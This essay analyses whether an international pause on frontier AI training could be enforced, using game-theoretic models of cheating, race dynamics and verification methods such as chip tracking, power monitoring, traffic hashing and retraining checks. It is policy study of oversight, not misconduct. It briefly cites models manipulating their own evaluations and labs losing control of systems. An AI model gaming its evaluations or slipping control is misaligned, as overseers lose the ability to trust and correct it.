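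Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, listed the possible consequences of a violation: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because it fades quickly. He also thought the injured government might not act, because it had other policies it valued more than answering a violation that had already happened.

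Iklé doubted that merely restoring the old balance would deter much cheating. A state that cheats wins if it succeeds, and if it is caught, it is back where it would have been without an agreement. He summed up this attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the repeated game, a return to racing is also the whole penalty, but it is often enough to deter cheating. Whether it is enough depends on how much the potential cheater values the agreement. A state that gets a payoff of 3 from mutual restraint and 1 from a race loses 2 when the agreement collapses. If it gets only 1.5 from restraint, it loses just 0.5, and may have joined mainly for the chance to cheat.

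Iklé therefore wanted a response that would leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. This would require what he called a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which would have to spend more on defence and risk a more intense military competition. The next table shows the lag condition applied to both of his concerns, with d at 0.9 and T at 5.

| B's payoff while the agreement holds | B's payoff after A responds | Longest lag the agreement survives |
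|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (restored race) | 6 periods |
| 1.5 | 1 (restored race) | 1 period |
| 3 | −1 (punitive response) | 10 periods |

The punitive response gives A more time, provided B believes that A would carry it out. That is harder to believe than a threat to resume training, because A might be better off racing instead. It would help to agree on the response before anyone cheats. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes that parties to an AI agreement define in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, with graduated steps such as closer inspection or a suspension of market access. B would then know what to expect, and A's leaders would find it harder to put off responding to a clear breach by calling for further study.

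In an agreement with many members, some may prefer to let others respond to a breach. Roberts observes that cheating may pose little threat to most of a treaty's members, who may then be unwilling to help enforce it. This would be less of a problem for an AI pause if every member feared the same system, but more of one if a breach only gave B an edge over A.

### A long future makes the first deal harder

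The lag condition implies that A and B should want their relationship to last, since a higher d makes cheating less attractive. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but adds an earlier stage in which the parties must choose among several possible agreements. Both prefer any of them to none, but they disagree about which is best. A state ahead in AI might want to freeze everyone's training at today's level, while its rival would want a cap high enough to let it catch up.

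Fearon models the bargaining stage as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its preferred terms until one gives in. The longer the agreement will last, the more the better terms are worth relative to what a side loses from a year's delay. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth about 20% more than the worse one. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, the chance that they agree within a year is about 63%. If they discount it by only 5%, that chance falls to 39%, and the expected wait doubles from one year to two. The agreement could also survive a detection lag twice as long.

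These figures describe the slowest of several possible outcomes in a model with only two deals on offer. Fearon concedes that compromise proposals might speed up agreement, and that bargaining theory does not clearly establish by how much. He offers Cold War history only as a preliminary check.

He argues that poor monitoring was one reason Washington and Moscow did not negotiate seriously over arms in the 1950s, but that hard bargaining was the larger obstacle. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and advised against giving up that bargaining power for little in return. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was easy to enforce because each side could detect a test and respond with its own. By the time of the SALT I talks of 1969 to 1972, satellites could monitor limits on missiles,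 and the two sides argued mostly over where to allow missile defences and which missiles to count.

Serious negotiations therefore tend to happen only where governments already expect they can enforce the result. Fearon predicts that governments without that expectation will discuss how to improve monitoring, sign vague commitments, or not negotiate at all. The US-Chinese dialogue of 2026, with its incident channel and loosely worded pledge on military AI, fits this prediction. But two governments that did not want limits could behave the same way, so the dialogue is weak evidence about what prevents a stronger agreement.

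If fast progress in AI leads leaders to think the race will be over in a few years, they have less reason to hold out for better terms, but they also have less to lose by cheating because they would give up fewer years of cooperation.

### Could a US-China pact work without trust?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued in September that the first workable AI safety pact should assume that the United States and China do not trust each other. She proposes that they agree on early-warning signs and on which development steps to slow or stop if those signs appear. Her examples of signs include a rapid rise in AI research carried out by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own evaluations, and unusual increases in compute. She accepts that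 perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance becomes the rational choice.

The games support much of this. In the repeated game, B keeps the pause because cheating would leave it worse off. This holds even if B is dishonest or hostile to A, and whatever A thinks of B's leaders. Detection doesn't have to be certain either. In the inspection example with a harsh penalty and a fixed schedule, a one-in-five chance of being caught was enough.

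A pact could work without trust in a rival's goodwill, but the parties would still need confidence in the inspections and in the response to violations. B must believe that A will act if B cheats, and A must believe the inspectors' evidence. Wagman herself argues that restraint makes sense for a government only when it is reasonably sure that its rival is holding back too.

Both governments must also prefer mutual restraint to a race. Daley warns that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", and that a state that expects a large and lasting lead would have little incentive to accept even monitoring. If either government expected such a lead, Wagman's pact would fail however well its inspectors worked.

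Wagman's warning signs also differ in how easily a rival could check them. An unusual increase in compute needs chips and electricity, which outsiders might notice. The amount of research that AI does by itself, or a model's behaviour in a private test, is visible mainly inside the laboratory. Unless A's inspectors can go in, that part of the pact would still depend on A trusting B's reports. Her claim is therefore more convincing for brakes tied to compute than for brakes tied to how a model behaves.

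Trust might also develop after the pact is signed. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that verification could mainly serve to create some initial trust, which then grows as each state sees the other keep the treaty. In the inspection game, however, an inspector who comes to trust B will inspect less, and B's temptation to cheat will return. A and B would therefore do better to commit to an inspection schedule, and the money for it, while they are still suspicious of each other.

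## Does defection become more likely as the stakes rise?

As AI systems become more capable, a state may gain more by breaking a pause, and an accident may do more harm. Whether agreements become harder to keep depends on which of these stakes are rising. In the repeated game, B keeps the agreement if its discount factor, d, is at least (T − C) / (T − R), so the effect depends on how the payoffs change relative to one another.

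Multiplying every payoff by ten turns a T, C and R of 5, 3 and 1 into 50, 30 and 10. The gain from cheating and the loss from ending the agreement both grow tenfold, so the threshold stays at 0.5. It moves when some payoffs change more than others.

| What changes | T | C | R | Lowest d at which B complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every payoff grows tenfold | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.5 |
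| Advancing alone brings more | 21 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Advancing alone brings far more | 101 | 3 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Mutual restraint brings more | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A two-sided race becomes ruinous | 5 | 3 | −15 | 0.1 |
| Any advance becomes more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

When T is 101, B's leaders must value the next period at 98% of the present one. If a period lasts a year, leaders who might lose office soon may not be that patient.

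The risk of a shared catastrophe lowers the threshold instead. If any state that advances, alone or in a race, runs a risk with an expected loss of x, then T and R both fall by x, and with the starting payoffs the threshold becomes (2 − x) / 4. It reaches zero when x is 2, because B then gains nothing by advancing alone. If the prize has meanwhile raised T to 21, x must reach 18 to remove that gain. With these payoffs, the agreement becomes easier to keep only if x rises by more than half as much as the prize.

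### Penalties have a ceiling

If B's cheating ends the agreement, B loses C − R, or 2, in every later period. At d = 0.9, those losses have a present value of 18. B therefore cheats if advancing alone for one period brings more than 18 above C, which happens when T exceeds 21. At T = 101, the gain is 98, so A would need further penalties worth 80 to deter B. Trade sanctions could supply some of that, but like fines on foreign companies they have a limit, since B can lose only the trade it has, while the gain from cheating may have no limit.

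A large enough prize could also prevent the penalty from ever arriving. The repeated game assumes that A can always respond, but a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its holder need no longer fear retaliation, would end the game. Suppose one period of cheating gives B such an advantage with probability w, after which B collects T forever. With probability 1 − w, the race resumes as before. B then complies only if

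d × (1 − w) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With the starting payoffs and d at 0.9, the agreement survives until w reaches about 44%. If w is above 50%, the agreement fails no matter how patient B's leaders are, because patient leaders also value permanent victory more. If T is 21, even a small chance of a decisive advantage breaks the agreement.

### Would winning bring lasting dominance?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that the winner of a race to AGI would dominate the losers. By AGI they mean AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. A small lead may not be enough for dominance, though advocates of racing seem to imagine a level of capability at which AI gives its owner power over anyone with a weaker system. For example, the owner of a level-30 system might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level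 29.

They also doubt that anyone could build a large lead. Pushing the frontier forward may be harder than catching up with it, and a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model outright. Observers generally placed AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced governments. Military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. A rival that feared defeat might also attack the leader's data centres.

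One objection is that AI could take over AI research and turn a small lead into a huge one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no state would hold the advantage. They concede that none of these points is conclusive and that better security might protect a lead.

They express their conclusion as a change in payoffs, starting from the case for racing, where T, C, R and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0. They first lower R to 1 because a race raises the risk of catastrophe, which reduces the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.33. They then lower T to 3 because dominance is less certain than it looks, which reduces it to zero. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but the order depends on how far T falls. If they had lowered T only to 3.5, the game would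 still be a prisoner's dilemma, though B would need a discount factor of only 0.2 to comply.

Their argument is more persuasive against permanent victory than against a temporary lead. Two years of military or economic superiority could be worth a great deal to B even if A eventually caught up. T would then be high and w low, and A could still deter B by threatening to respond.

### What rivals know about each other

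The payoffs above treat advancing as a single choice, but a state in a race also decides how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that decision. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take. The team with the highest score, its ability minus its precautions, builds the first powerful AI. The more precautions the winner took, the less likely a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and a value from 0 to 1 if a rival wins safely. A team's enmity is how much it loses when a rival wins safely. At full enmity, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

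The next table gives the probability of disaster when abilities can differ by up to twice the boost from dropping all precautions.

| | No team knows any team's ability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity measures how much a team has at stake in beating its rivals. In the two-team race, halving enmity almost halves the risk when teams have some information. More surprisingly, information can itself raise the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has good reason to cut corners, while one that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

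That finding suggests that openness may not calm a race, but it rests partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, decisiveness determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of both sides' abilities is safer than private knowledge when luck matters a lot, because states that find they are far apart compete less. It is more dangerous when a small lead is likely to settle the race. In the paper's main example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a state ahead by a tenth of the full range of precautions has about a 65% chance of winning.

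Inspectors who report that A and B are nearly level could therefore make both less careful if the leaders think a few weeks' lead would decide the outcome. An agreement might avoid this by letting inspectors confirm that each side is keeping to a limit without revealing how good its models are.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. American spending then rose until the bomb project took 0.4% of national income in 1944. The sequence fits their model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which alone would explain much of the spending.

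A state's position in the race also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of technology races, finds that a moderately adversarial laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the two are bitter rivals and the laggard is close behind, it may gamble. People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. Being behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. However, participants in this experiment bore their risks alone, whereas a government would be weighing a risk that its rival shared.

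### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a disaster is never worse than defeat by the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses is slower but takes no risk, and it can still win. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both states equally. The loss from that catastrophe is L, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 0 when the winner takes everything.

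The model has four possible outcomes. The values of L below follow from its formulas when the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable.

| Outcome | What the states do | Evenly matched rivals | Leader has a 90% chance if both choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | L below 1.6 | L below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | L from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
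| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | L from 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | L above 8.9 | L above 3.7 |

A worse catastrophe therefore moves both states towards a pause, though a laggard may hold out longer than the leader. Reducing the winner's advantage has a similar effect. If a safe defeat were worth 0.3 rather than nothing, the two thresholds for evenly matched rivals would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9.

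The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. The model also assumes that a pause removes the risk entirely, and that the states choose only once, so neither can punish the other later. The last assumption probably makes a pause look harder to sustain than it would be in a repeated game.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, two states are already racing and each must decide when to deploy. Suppose deployment costs 10 and the system has an even chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first state to deploy gets a prize V and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose L. The payoffs are

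deploying first: 0.5 × V − 0.5 × L − 10
letting the rival deploy: −0.5 × L.

The loss from catastrophe, L, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Each state wants to deploy first once V exceeds 20, whether L is 100 or a million. But a state can expect to be better off than if nobody deployed only when V exceeds 20 + L. With L at 100, a state would rush to deploy a system worth anything from 20 to 120, even though it expected to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows with L.

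In Roussel's model, a state that pauses makes catastrophe less likely, at least if it goes on to win, whereas in Tan's the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. Tan draws a similar distinction between his model and one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before a race begins and a large enough risk can sustain cooperation.

Tan's example extends to both cases. If a state lowers the probability of catastrophe by p when it waits, it deploys only if 0.5 × V − 10 is greater than p × L.

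| What happens if B waits | Change in the probability of catastrophe | B deploys if V exceeds (L = 100) | B deploys if V exceeds (L = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys | Falls by 50 points | 120 | 1,020 |
| A deploys a somewhat safer system | Falls by 10 points | 40 | 220 |
| A deploys an equally risky system | No change | 20 | 20 |
| A deploys a less safe system | Rises by 5 points | 10 | 0 |

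The top row resembles nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the bottom row, B thinks its own system is safer than A's. The worse the potential catastrophe, the more B wants to deploy first, because it believes it is protecting everyone. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

If both sides believe in the agreement, B is in the top row, where its restraint helps prevent a catastrophe. If B suspects that A is about to deploy, it moves to the third row, and the size of the catastrophe no longer matters. Greater danger can therefore strengthen a verified pause but do little to save one that is already breaking down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh with similar results. In that model, low risk sustains a perpetual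 race between two firms, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain.

In all of these models, a smaller gap between winning and losing reduces the danger. In Tan's example with L at 100, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the prize would remove the suicide region. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a related bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of leadership are high, the bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

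Gan estimates how much of the racing between companies, rather than states, comes from competition for the prize. He models three laboratories as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of that difference on average, or 44% if the risk at full speed is only 25%. The rest arises because each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan takes the racing speed and the 75% risk from a published scenario, and sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research. The percentages therefore depend heavily on assumptions, but they suggest that making companies fully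 aware of the danger would not be enough to slow them.

### Why a good compliance record can mislead

States keep most of their treaties, often with little threat of punishment. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that enforcement was overrated. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended clearer rules, technical help and more openness.

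Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but rejected the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut its music budget, so that its orchestras rehearse far less. She finds that they make about as many mistakes in concerts as orchestras in a rival district that kept its funding, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to sign, and they tend to avoid promises they expect someone to break.

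Downs and his co-authors call a treaty deep if it requires states to behave very differently than they would without it. In their example, two countries with 100% tariffs agree to lower them, and each punishes cheating by suspending the deal. Two periods of punishment are enough to enforce a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't enforce a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the value of the treaty as the cut gets deeper.

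The history of arms control gives some support to the view that states often comply with agreements because those agreements require little change. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required the superpowers to reduce some launchers but left room for their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%, much as both had planned. In trade, enforcement grew stronger as commitments deepened. Previously, a government could block a ruling against itself, but when countries agreed to larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made approval of retaliation nearly automatic.

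The START agreement is harder for them to explain. It cut nuclear warheads by about 40% and had no special provisions for punishment. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the treaty may have demanded less of Moscow than the size of the cut suggests. That may be right, but nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so it is easy to decide afterwards that any treaty kept without punishment must have been shallow. They admit that their measure of depth is crude.

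Their warning still applies to AI, where commitments so far are shallow. The US-Chinese incident channel would restrict neither country's training. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Perfect compliance with either would be weak evidence that A and B would keep a cap on training, since members of both have little to gain by cheating.

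### What do governments think is at stake?

B's leaders will act on what they believe the payoffs are, and they may be badly wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961 the US had learned that the Soviet Union had four, against 40 American ones. The US kept building anyway, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

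American officials have often described AI as a contest the country must win. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first, and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite both as signs of growing support for racing. They also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), who found that neither public statements nor known investments showed that China was racing towards AGI. A secret programme might leave little public trace, though, and evidence from 2025 may not describe Chinese policy at the end of 2026.

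Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They point to warnings by scientists, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, after which several governments founded AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that the danger reached the political agenda. Their model, however, depends on how leaders would weigh catastrophe against defeat, for which the evidence is weaker. One of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, lasted only until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

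Public statements are an uncertain guide to governments' intentions. Officials may exaggerate a race in order to win funding, or stress the dangers in the hope that a rival will slow down. But such statements can still change a rival's calculations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a government that races because it expects its opponent to race may persuade the opponent that restraint is hopeless, and so cause the race it feared.

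## What can inspectors verify, and what could stay hidden?

Verification could give governments better evidence about a rival than the rival's public statements do. Verifying a limit on training mostly means knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, checking how declared chips are used, and finding undeclared chips. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that run most AI.) They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to declared chips. Undeclared chips get less, although they are the most likely to defeat an agreement.

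Many of the ideas go back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. Shavit proposed that chips log what they run, inspectors rerun parts of a declared training run to check it, and governments track chips from the factory onwards. Since then, engineers have demonstrated location checks on real chips. Researchers have also repeated some AI workloads exactly and detected training in simulated power readings, but no government yet operates the whole system.

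### Tracking new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a registry in which inspectors record each AI chip as it leaves the production line and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. The parties would normally refuse to send chips anywhere else and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor.

This is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. It also dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large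 and complex, and they expect it to remain so for some years.

The registry would therefore need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, whether or not they joined the agreement, and from China for the chips its own factories make. It would also have to keep up with production. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or almost 9,000 a day, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

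Inspectors need to know that a chip stays where it was installed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method and a high-tech one. In the low-tech method, inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

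The high-tech method uses response times. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature made with its secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Network delays make the chip look further away than it is, so the test gives a maximum distance, not an exact position. The test also depends on the key staying secret.

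Engineers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary that argues for adopting them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that response-time checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the best available system, at a substantial but affordable cost. But it also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

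The US Congress has been considering requiring something like this for exported chips. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three such bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

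In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that a March version of the bill lists "periodic" audits as one way to comply, and argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice. The inspection game supports this argument. The March version also gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the bill's main requirement.

Weak tracking lets smugglers get around existing export controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If they were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the pause threshold in A and B's agreement, in about 64 days. Under an agreement, unlike under export controls, the state receiving the chips would have consented to inspections, which would help against smugglers but less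 against a government that is itself cheating.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

After inspectors have found a data centre and counted its chips, they still have to make sure that it isn't running a forbidden training job. Scher and Thiergart's approach is "compute accounting". The operator records what its chips did, inspectors check the record, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

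Larger data centres are easier to find, but inspectors must account for a larger share of their computing time to rule out a run of a given size. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for declarations in A and B's agreement, takes about 290,000 H100-days. A site with 10,000 H100s has a million chip-days available over 100 days, so inspectors must account for at least 71% of them to rule out such a run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, they must account for more than 97% over the same period.

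#### Measuring power

A power meter can help inspectors check whether the record is plausible. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate at once and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips running inference, which means answering users' requests, have no shared rhythm because the requests arrive at different times.

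*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, and inspectors could attach one to the site's power supply without seeing any code. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method identified at least 96% of it in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

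Those results come from simulated data centres, and other equipment with a similar cycle could also set off the alarm. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three alarms a day at an innocent site, so inspectors would have to look for a pattern over many periods before accusing anyone. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying workloads by power use would probably be difficult against a determined state. The new method makes this look more promising, but it still needs testing on a real data centre.

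#### Recording network traffic

Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that calculates a hash of all the data passing through, which is a short string that acts as a fingerprint. Changing any part of the data would change the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

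The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there confirm that the data fits the hash and check whether the declared computation really produces the recorded output. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

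1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of a data centre's records are false, inspectors who make 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles. They need only 320 checks for the same chance if 1% are false.

The device would split the light in the fibre so that each side could watch what the other received, and the two governments wouldn't need to trust the same processor. It is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would work only if inspectors physically monitored the site to confirm that all the traffic went through the device.

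#### Rerunning part of the work

Neither a power reading nor a hash proves that a developer described a training run honestly. For that, inspectors can repeat a sample of the work, as Shavit suggested. A simple version has four steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and gives inspectors a hash of each one.
2. Inspectors choose one interval between two snapshots at random.
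3. A computer in a secure facility starts from the earlier snapshot and repeats the training with the declared code and data.
4. Inspectors check whether the result matches the later snapshot.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar procedure for customers who want to check that a company trained a model as promised. The procedure divides the training into blocks and recomputes some of them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the stored data. The recomputed numbers only need to be close to the originals, because different hardware and software round them slightly differently.

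*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that inspectors could reproduce inference outputs from Nvidia hardware down to the last bit without slowing the original work. The operator has to record the hardware model, the exact parameters and a few other details, and avoid one class of arithmetic functions. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough to check a sample, however large the data centre was. This could help confirm that a site that claims to be serving users is doing so.

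Rerunning a sample of a training run can take little compute. If a developer divides a run into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 1% of them, inspectors who repeat 320 intervals have a 96% chance of finding a false one, using about 3% of the compute of the original training. With a million intervals, the same 320 checks would use 0.03%. But sampling declared work can't reveal a run that the developer never declared, so inspectors need compute accounting to detect those.

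#### Relying on the chip itself

A chip could also sign a statement about the code it had run, and inspectors would use the signature to confirm that the statement came from a genuine chip. This is called attestation. Some leading AI chips already support a version of it through "confidential computing", which lets two parties run a program they have both reviewed on data that each keeps private from the other.

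In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues see great potential in these existing features but are wary of adding new ones. Chips are extremely complicated, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it. A new feature would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Devices outside the chip might be ready after as little as several months of focused work.

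Experts disagree widely about how well any of this would work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for building verification into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It also doubts that confidential computing can keep secrets safe from every government.

#### Limiting what a site can do

Inspectors might need to know less about a site if it were unsuited to training. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips answering questions mainly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The site could still serve users efficiently but would struggle to train a large model.

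This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code. But they would have to visit and monitor the site, and a government that also wanted to train permitted models would need other data centres.

### How six layers back one another up

Every verification method so far has some weakness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes six largely independent layers, so that one could reveal a violation that another missed.

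| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Could give the most detailed view of what a chip does | A state may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | Engineers could add them to existing data centres | Inspectors would probably need a trusted computing facility to check the results |
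| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and almost ready to use | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents in other treaties | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | May work without the other state's consent | Outsiders find the evidence hard to check |

Combining layers helps because they tend to fail for different reasons. If a supplier had built a secret flaw into B's chips, the chips' own reports would be unreliable, but A's inspectors could still read the power meter. If the meter showed something odd, they could ask the engineers who were on duty at the time. If each layer caught half of all violations, three independent layers would together catch 87.5%, and six would catch more than 98%.

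Real layers are unlikely to be so independent. Meters and network taps, for instance, work only where inspectors have installed them, so neither would help at a site that nobody knew about. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Their analysis covers only operations that use thousands of chips for several months.

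Whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance much sooner. If 200 people knew about a secret project and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which may be wrong in a country where informants face severe punishment.

Governments could make reporting more attractive. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to a US programme that gives people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, would extend interviews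 beyond researchers to data-centre operators, hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians, on the grounds that they might reveal an undeclared facility.

### What could work within a few years?

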